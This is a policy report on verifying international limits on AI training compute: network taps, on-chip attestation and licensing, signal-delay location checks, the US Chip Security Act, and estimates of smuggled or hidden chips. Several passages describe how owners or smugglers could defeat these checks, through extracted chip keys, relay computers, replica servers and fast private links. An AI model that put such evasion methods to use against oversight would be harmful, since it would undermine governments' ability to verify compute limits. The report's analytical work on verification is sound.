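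Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference less clear. Much of its computation is running a model to generate attempts at a task, which looks like inference, but the results are then used to update the model's parameters. An inference-only site could do much of this work while the updates happen elsewhere. The verifier would have to control which models enter the site and where its output goes. Negotiators would have to decide whether generating training data counts as permitted inference.

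### What separates a rack from a data center

Cankaya wants a verification system that owners can install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. These are requirements for the finished design, not a forecast of when it will be ready. The few months of work estimated in the fingerprinting paper would produce one demonstration device. Turning that device into a system that can cover a data center would take several more steps.

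Engineers first need to know how much traffic the taps must handle. The cost estimate for taps on outside connections assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times what customers' questions and the answers to them would require, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. Commercial taps already record traffic for stock exchanges and police wiretaps, so much of the technology exists. But the most advanced device for removing hidden messages uses a reprogrammable switch, and a treaty would probably need simpler circuits that nobody can reprogram. Amodo is still testing whether a glass splitter can divert enough light from the faster cables inside a cluster without disrupting the connection, and the result will affect how soon anyone can tap a training run.

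The sealed recomputation facility needs much stricter protection than the data center around it. A leak of one kilobit a second would take about 250 years to copy a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, but it would carry about 11 megabytes a day, easily enough for a written description of a valuable training method. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. The owner and the verifier must also agree on how to supply the facility with power, data and instructions without creating a new way for data to leak, and on whether each data center gets its own facility or several share one. In its review for Plan A, Amodo graded the security of the recomputation server as not on track. Better zero-knowledge proofs could make much of this work unnecessary.

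Someone also has to make sure that every cable has a tap and that the taps stay in place. The Cankaya design leaves secure installation for later and assumes that guards, cameras and sensors watch the site continuously. It relies on inspecting the glass components and wiring, which are simple enough to check, instead of proving that a complicated chip contains no backdoor. This avoids years of work on trusted chips, but the evidence means little until the verifier has permission to station people and equipment in the building.

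The system then has to scale to large sites. If each monitored group contains 250 chips, a site with 100,000 chips needs taps around 400 groups. Manufacturers would have to supply these devices in large numbers, along with shielding and power filters that block other routes for data to leave the racks. Existing filters of the necessary quality are made in small production runs with a lot of manual assembly. Sampling keeps the number of reruns almost constant as a site grows, but the work of installing, inspecting and guarding the equipment increases with every rack.

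## How long on-chip mechanisms take to reach the installed chips

If AI chips could reliably report their own work, a verifier would need far less equipment in each rack. Recent Nvidia chips can already sign statements about the software they are running. The functions that would help most with a training cap, such as a tamper-resistant count of operations, still need development. Most designs would also put these functions only in new chips, so covering most of the world's computing power would take years.

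### How attestation works

A chip attests to its work in five steps:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can produce them.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and calculates its hash. Engineers call this measuring the firmware.
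3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the measurements with those of approved firmware.

This shows only that something holding the key reported approved firmware. To learn what the chip did, the verifier has to rely on the firmware to keep records. Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, which are signed records stating, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and data. An owner might delete an awkward certificate, so the chip would also keep a count that the owner can't edit. If the count is 50 and the owner hands over 49 certificates, the verifier knows one is missing.

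Making sure the certificates are true is harder. The owner would declare which parts of memory hold the model and the training data, and the firmware would have to check that declaration even if the owner disguised the code. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. A cheater could also connect chips that keep records to chips that don't, so chips would need to check one another before working together.

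Attestation is also limited to what hardware can measure. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) points out that attestation can show how much computing a model used but not whether the result was harmful. That is enough to verify a cap on FLOP but not a limit on dangerous capabilities.

### What current chips do and what designers want to add

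Confidential computing relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protected computing across a whole rack of its new Rubin chips, at close to normal speed. This makes Ansari's April 2026 report that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips out of date. But Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI, so very few installed chips can run protected jobs across a whole rack. A training run on 100,000 chips would also span about 1,400 racks, and the verifier would have to link the reports from all of them.

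Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who want to hide their data from the cloud provider. They don't restrict how much a chip computes or for whom. Designers have proposed adding meters, limits on the links between chips, and licenses that expire.

The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter. One alternative is to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of it when a usage allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. FlexHEGs would put the meter in their own processor, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes as a way to make verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behavior.

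Limits on the links between chips would allow full-speed communication only within an approved group. Under one proposal, traffic outside the group would have to stay below 1 gigabyte a second. These limits would restrict how many chips can work together and could also help verify how an owner has arranged a cluster, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing.

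With licensing, a chip would slow down or stop unless its owner regularly obtained a new signed license. One scheme would limit an unlicensed chip to 1% of normal performance. At the speed assumed for the example cap, a license for 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use 100,000 such licenses. Each request could require a fresh signature from the chip, which would stop owners from stockpiling licenses. For chips without a permanent network connection, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests periodic reauthorization, with inspections where necessary.

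### From the first design to most of the stock

Chip companies would have to design the mechanism, have it manufactured and let skilled attackers test it. Owners would then have to buy enough of the new chips to outweigh the old ones. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and then four years to spread. The estimate comes from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the think tank CNAS. On that estimate, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

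The last stage can be checked with simple arithmetic. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year, every new chip carries the mechanism, and owners keep all their old chips. After n years, total computing power is g^n times as large, but the old chips still provide the same amount, so the share without the mechanism is 1/g^n.

The stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A more recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, is that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The table shows the share of computing power that would still lack the mechanism at several growth rates.

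| Years after all new chips carry it | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 2.6 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 13% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

At the current rate, the mechanisms would cover about 94% of computing power in three years. With development taking between 18 months and four years, the total would be four and a half to seven years, so work that starts in January 2027 would reach that coverage between mid-2031 and the end of 2033. Installation would add another quarter or two, the delay Epoch AI assumes between a chip's sale and its first use.

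This calculation depends on chip sales continuing to boom. A strict cap on training might reduce demand for chips. If installed computing power grew only 1.5 times a year, a fifth of it would still lack the mechanism after four years. If a treaty froze the stock of chips, the mechanism would spread only as owners replaced old ones.

A mechanism's reach also depends on which companies adopt it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. If Nvidia alone adopted the mechanism and its chips made up 60% of new computing power, about 41% of installed computing power would still lack it after four years, and that share would never fall below 40%. Governments could require adoption more easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari worries that this concentration could erode before the mechanisms are ready.

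The mechanism could also cover about 90% of the world's AI computing power without being in any chip in China. Only about 10% of AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

For a cap on FLOP, though, the number of old chips matters more than their share. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach about 350 million by the end of 2028. If every chip sold after that had the mechanism, the older chips would soon be a small minority, but 1% of them could complete the example run in less than a day. Each extra year of development would multiply the number of older chips by 2.6.

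Owners will retire some old chips as they fail or become too expensive to run. Replacing chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the stock of chips at the end of 2025 had five times as much computing power as those 4 million. Until the old chips are gone, inspectors would have to monitor them in some other way.

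The same growth makes it risky to rush security testing. Engineers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but they usually can't fix a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip. If attackers found a circuit flaw two years after sales began, about 85% of the world's computing power would be on flawed chips. The red team therefore needs to test the chips before mass production.

### Adding mechanisms to chips already in use

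A firmware update could reach many existing chips. Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022. At that rate, chips sold before 2023 made up only about 3% of the stock three years later, so most of Nvidia's share probably comes from generations with the necessary keys. New firmware could make secure startup compulsory, or perhaps require licenses and use the existing counters as a crude meter. Its security would still depend on the underlying circuits, which Nvidia did not design to resist tampering by the chips' owner.

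Owners could also put existing chips in tamper-evident enclosures, which would show inspectors whether anyone had interfered. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed FlexHEGs as an addition to AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate was for a retrofitted version. With eight chips per server and one enclosure per server, a million chips would need 125,000 enclosures, so the pace would depend on how quickly factories could make them and crews could install them, rather than on chip sales.

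Forecasts for this work have been too optimistic so far. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was a consolidated research effort, but Ansari still listed FlexHEGs as lacking prototypes in April 2026. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests taking about a year off the CNAS timeline for the ideal solutions because there has been some progress since. It also notes that CNAS appears to have expected chip companies to lead, which hasn't happened with tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware. A full year may therefore be too much to subtract, because an outside firm can build an enclosure but can't put a new circuit into Nvidia's next chip.

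### Weaknesses of attestation

Security features in ordinary processors have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure startup. Baker and colleagues cite these cases, but they also note that iPhones have become much harder to break into since the mid-2010s.

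A treaty would put these features under more pressure than cloud customers do, because the chip's owner has it for years and may have a state's laboratories to examine it. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia does not intend the protections on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. An attacker who extracts a chip's key can use another machine to sign false reports in that chip's name. The parties can revoke a stolen key only after they learn of the theft.

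Physical monitoring with cameras and seals would help by making it harder to take a chip to a laboratory. A verifier could also require each chip to answer a signed challenge every few seconds. A missing answer could prompt an inspection, though it would not prove tampering, because AI chips often break down.

### Why rivals would distrust each other's chips

Attestation requires the verifier to trust whoever issued the key instead of the chip's owner, which may be no improvement between the United States and China.

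A Chinese company that uses American chips has reason to worry about sabotage and spying. A chip's maker normally approves its firmware, and the US government might force an American maker to add a hidden function that copies data or disables the chip in a crisis. Licenses would add to this worry because the issuer could shut down a data center by refusing to renew them. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. One remedy is to require several governments to agree before anyone can withhold a license. Baker and colleagues suggest another, in which the owner issues its own licenses from a few known chips, and the verifier can see which chips are in use but can't turn them off.

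The United States would have the opposite worry about chips designed in China. Beijing could order the designer to hand over copies of the keys or to build chips that underreport their work. China would have the same problem on a much larger scale when it checked American data centers, because about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and American companies designed most of the chips.

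Inspecting a sample of chips could settle some of this. Engineers can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a few. If an owner had a million H100s and had altered 10,000 of them, enough to finish the example run in nine and a half months, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including an altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million.

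Inspectors would also have to recognize the alteration among tens of billions of transistors. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether they could, and know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because inspectors could examine only the security circuits and work faster by scanning different layers of several copies at once. A backdoor built into the design would be in every chip, so inspectors might need only a few samples to find it. But the designer would have to disclose at least part of the design, and chip companies guard their designs closely.

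Inspectors could not tell whether the factory had kept copies of the keys, however many chips they took apart, so the parties would need to supervise the creation of the keys or replace the maker's keys after delivery. Sampling is also unlikely to find a single altered chip, and one could be enough to steal data from a protected group.

The two sides could avoid much of this by putting the security functions on a separate, simpler chip. Harack and colleagues suggest making it with older manufacturing methods so that both sides could inspect it properly or produce it together. The AI chip could then remain untrusted, although the separate chip would monitor its work less directly.

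### Whether strong limits need on-chip tools

The best argument for on-chip tools is precision. They can examine code and data directly, whereas inspectors using taps and power sensors have to infer what a chip did from outside. The fastest connections between chips are also very hard to tap because they are proprietary and close to the processor. Baker and colleagues think on-chip tools could eventually have the smallest margins of error. Expiring licenses could also hamper hidden clusters, which inspectors never visit.

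External equipment is faster to deploy than new on-chip mechanisms because it can go into existing data centers, and easier to trust because both sides can help to design it. Harack and colleagues think that states might design, build and deploy it in as little as several months of focused effort, while new on-chip mechanisms would take several years to cover a meaningful share of computing power. The estimate of several months looks optimistic, given the unfinished work on taps and secure recomputation.

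There is little reason to wait for new chips before setting a first cap at 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would use 8% of a year's chip time at a company with 100,000 H100s, and even fairly imprecise external checks can catch that. On-chip tools would become more valuable as the cap fell. If negotiators lowered it by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms, a run at the cap would use 0.3% of the same company's annual chip time after three years, and 0.03% after five. Outside measurements would probably be too imprecise by then to catch such a run.

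Development of on-chip mechanisms would therefore have to start several years before they were needed for the stricter limits. If governments waited until external equipment was no longer precise enough, it would take another four and a half to seven years before most installed chips had the mechanisms, and governments would have many more old chips to monitor in the meantime.

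## Chip location checks and the US bills that would require them

Location checks could arrive much sooner than other on-chip functions, because recent chips already hold the secret keys these checks need. A chip can give evidence of where it is by answering messages from a server at a known place. The US Congress is considering legislation that could put these checks on exported AI chips. This would test an on-chip mechanism against owners who have a reason to defeat it.

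### How signal delay limits distance

A chip location check adds timing to the signed challenge used in attestation. A landmark server, whose location the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can't have come from far away. The verifier multiplies the time by the speed of the signal and halves the result to account for the round trip, which gives the farthest the chip could be from the server.

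Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in glass fiber, which would lower the limit to about 1,000 km, but only if the signal traveled through fiber. Microwave radio travels at almost the full speed of light, so a chip 1,300 km away on a straight radio link could answer in about 9 milliseconds.

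For a server in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds is enough to rule out that the chip is in China, since the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away. Bangkok is a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds.

Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a congested network or a slow signature could cause a chip in the right place to fail. The verifier can allow extra time for this, but each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the distance at which a cheater could pass. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could also use private fiber and fast connections to make a chip seem closer. The signals can't travel faster than light, but they could fool a verifier who set the time limit by measuring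 ordinary internet traffic, which takes slower and less direct routes.

A correct answer shows that something holding the chip's key was within the circle at that moment. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Hainan and leaves a computer in Singapore to respond in its place. That computer has to forward each challenge to Hainan and wait at least 13 milliseconds for the signature, unless the smuggler has extracted the chip's key and copied it onto the computer. The computer can then sign at once, and the check is worthless for that chip. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless a design flaw made extraction easy or someone stole the maker's copies. An attacker who took over the landmark server could falsify the timing without any of the keys.

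A smuggler could also not answer the check. Chips in a crate or a warehouse can't respond either, so silence doesn't prove smuggling, and the check works only if somebody follows up. Broken chips make following up harder. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% were replaced each year because of hardware failures. At that rate, about 22,500 of five million chips abroad would fail and go silent for good each year. An owner who has sold a chip to a smuggler can claim that it broke, so the verifier would need to see the broken chip.

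### Inspections, cameras and chips sent by post

The alternative of satellite positioning would require an outdoor antenna at each site, because the signals are too weak to reach most servers inside a data center. The chips or servers would also need a receiver, and the owner could feed false signals into the antenna.

Labels can mislead inspectors who examine chips in person. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Checking serial numbers against a list would not have exposed the replicas, but asking the chips to sign a cryptographic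 challenge would have, so physical inspections and signed challenges work well together.

Inspecting a site by video costs less than visiting it. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee carrying a camera through the building. AI could fake the feed in real time, so the auditor would make requests the owner can't predict, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can also film one another, and laser scanners can monitor the same space independently.

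Another method is for officials to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. That leaves enough time to retrieve a single chip from another country, since a courier could fly one from southern China to Singapore in an afternoon. It would be much harder to recover hundreds of chips at once without anybody noticing. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a swapped serial number.

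Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be in use within about a year, and rated each one's maturity, effectiveness and intrusiveness. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips* the same month, September 2026. It judged methods by whether their results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required | CSET's ranking |
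|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive | One of the two most feasible |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | One of the two most feasible |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Less robust than signal delay |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Less robust than signal delay |
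| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Less robust than signal delay |
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | – |

The columns between the method and CSET's ranking come from Avellar and Grunewald. They and CSET agree on using signal delay as the routine check and having inspectors follow up on suspicious results, but they disagree about posted chips. CSET probably has the better argument on posted chips, given how quickly a chip can travel.

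Avellar and Grunewald are also more enthusiastic than CSET. They say smugglers could evade signal delay, but still rate its effectiveness as high because they count a method as useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, but thinks "significant shortcomings" limit their net value and have received too little attention.

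The cost estimates are easier to reconcile. Avellar and Grunewald cite costs of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Even the top of that range is less than the price of 420 H100s at $30,000 each. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The system it recommends includes physical inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald's figures leave out. Inspectors would probably cost far more than servers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces US export controls, already has too few people and outdated technology.

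CSET recommends that regulators first let companies choose their own methods, and decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. It wants a single organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. It also wants an independent operator to run the servers, because a chip company that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

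The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have been evading the restrictions. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters of plans for a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The method would show which country a chip was in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Two sources said that Alphabet already used something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

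On May 15, 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House. The bill had four sponsors from each party, including Foster. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a Senate version the same month, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The original House text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips.

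Later drafts gave companies more time and choice. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, dated July 15, 2025, made signal delay one option alongside audits and company certifications. An August 2025 amendment extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

In June, Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Under this *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a "chip security mechanism" could be any of the following:

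- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The deadlines apply to Commerce. Chipmakers and exporters would have to comply once its requirement took effect. The dates in the last column assume the bill becomes law on December 31, 2026.

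| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses possible improvements, then repeats this annually for three years | Two years | December 2028 |
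| Commerce may require improvements found in the first assessment | Two years after the assessment | Up to December 2030 |

The amendment covers chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one, and exempts chips in the United States. The location check would have to run on the keys and circuits that chips already have, because the amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require changes to hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, harmed national security interests and left more foreign chips uncovered than its other powers could deal with.

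Some of the wording also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required a final rule that "includes" a duty to report chips whose location nobody could confirm. In the June text, the rule "may include" one. Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman adds that Commerce may, but need not, record where each exported chip is and who uses it.

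Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212. That month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports. In November all three measures were still under consideration. Rehman wrote on November 18 that negotiations continued and that the final text was due in December. The Act was therefore still a proposal at the start of December 2026, with a good chance of passing if negotiators keep it in the defense bill.

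### Chipmakers and China respond

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

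Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country they are in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's servers, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Engineers had already built a rudimentary version for the H100. It is hard to defend calling these checks infeasible, though their performance against smugglers is still untested.

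Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have backed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These companies could gain business from the bill, while chipmakers could lose some.

Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In reply, the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill explicitly forbids these things. That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, and the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers, which would matter to a foreign buyer worried about being cut off in a crisis.

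China objected before any of this became law. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China had some reason to be suspicious, because Foster's original plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. The dispute shows that an export-control tool could be hard to reuse in a treaty, even if it can only report a location.

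### What a treaty could learn from export checks

If many exporters choose signal delay, engineers will learn how often compliant chips fail to respond, how many servers a region needs, how to keep the list of chips correct after resales, and whether investigators can keep up with the leads. Laboratory tests can't show any of this. The assessment due two years after the law takes effect may be the most useful result for treaty negotiators. It must include an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms at scale, and Commerce must report the results in unclassified form, though it can add a classified annex. Few such estimates have been published for any on-chip mechanism.

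But exporters might not choose signal delay. An American cloud company with data centers in Malaysia could use the second option and periodically state that its chips are all there. If most large owners did this, the law would produce many such statements but little evidence about keys or servers. CSET's flexible first stage carries the same risk, so Commerce would learn much about signal delay only if it required at least some exporters to use it.

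The checks would also cover only part of the world's AI computing power. About 72% of the computing power companies have added since 2022 is in the United States, where the law would not apply. If the other 28% keeps growing at 2.6 times a year, and every chip sold abroad from December 2027 has a signal-delay check, the checks would cover about 62% of the computing power abroad by December 2028, or 17% of the world's. Chinese-made chips would reduce that share. A firmware update could raise it by adding checks to Nvidia chips already abroad, but the June text imposes its requirement when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so owners of other chips might not have to update them.

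A treaty between equals would have to include American data centers, and China would not accept landmark servers run by Nvidia or certified by BIS. Distrust of the servers may be easier to resolve than distrust of the chips in general, because each side could run its own servers and measure its own delays. A chip can respond to two servers as easily as one. But China would still depend on an American company for the keys in most of the chips it was checking.

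Treaty inspectors would also need a more precise location than export officials do. An export official mainly wants to know that a chip is outside China, and a circle hundreds of kilometers wide can show that. Inspectors enforcing a training cap want to know that the chip is still in the declared building. To place it within 15 km, they would need a response in a tenth of a millisecond. If the chip took one millisecond to sign, the delay would add 150 km to the circle's radius. Inspectors could use landmark servers to detect that an owner had moved declared chips to a distant province, but they would still need cameras, seals and visits to find chips moved to the next town.

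Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip computed. The check would give the same result for a chip in an approved data center in Johor whether the chip was serving a hospital or training a model above the cap for a customer in another country. Avellar and Grunewald propose checks on customers and uses, including audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. These could reveal that a customer had rented enough chips for a very large training run, but not whether the run took place.

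Location checks are therefore likely to be the first on-chip tool in wide use, but also the one that helps least with the hardest part of verifying a cap. They could still save time. Negotiators who met in 2029 would have about a year of results from exported chips, and perhaps a register of those chips if Commerce used its power to keep one. The agencies and companies involved would also have practice at issuing challenges, replacing compromised keys and investigating chips that don't respond, which more advanced on-chip tools will require.

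## How much computing power could escape detection

Location checks, power probes and network taps cover only chips that the verifier knows about. A state could pass every inspection of its declared data centers and train a prohibited model somewhere else. Estimates of how many chips could escape detection range from a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents to about three million. About 7,900 H100-equivalents running for a year would be enough to exceed the example cap of 10^26 FLOP.

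### Where undetected computing power could come from

A violator could divert chips before the agreement starts, make or buy them secretly afterward, or misuse chips it has declared.

Analysts estimate how many chips are already missing by comparing production with known ownership. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributes 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

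Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, Epoch AI had located the buildings for only about 15% of the chips. Its list now covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power.

Chips made after the agreement starts should be easier to track, because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the parties couldn't track a factory's output, they could shut the factory down. But if the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.6 times a year, companies will add more than 200 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and losing even 0.1% of that to a hidden project would give it more than 200,000.

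Computing on declared chips could escape detection during any working time that the verifier can't explain. If that is 3% of working time at a company with a million H100s, there is room for nearly four runs at the cap. Until workload checks leave less than 3% unexplained, as much computing power could escape detection through misuse of declared chips as through hidden chips.

### The evidence from chip smuggling

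The best evidence on diversion comes from smuggling under US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI's analysts estimated in two ways how much computing power has been smuggled into China. For the first, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of vendors in China, where selling the chips is legal, by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 vendors, most selling between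 about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000.

The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases, involving Supermicro's servers and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion, and most of the allegations remain unproven in court. The published range is also probably too narrow, because averaging the two methods produced a narrower range than either gave alone. That is reasonable only if their errors are independent, but both methods draw on some of the same reporting about some of the same chips.

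CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier estimate that covers only 2024, put the number of chips smuggled that year at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, they would have been about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

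Future inspectors could still see many of the smuggled chips, which are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centers and which Beijing could declare. But the United States would have no good figure to compare with the declaration. Epoch AI's estimate is so wide that China could declare 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and leave out another 1.2 million without contradicting it.

### Looking for the buildings

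Satellites can find large data centers without the host's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of many hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

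Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters and paper mills have constant loads too. Pilz and Heim, whom Scher and Thiergart cite, estimated in 2023 that the world had about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart also note that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building filled with new chips in five years would have about ten times the computing power of one filled today. A violator would need new chips to benefit from this, which is another reason to track chip production.

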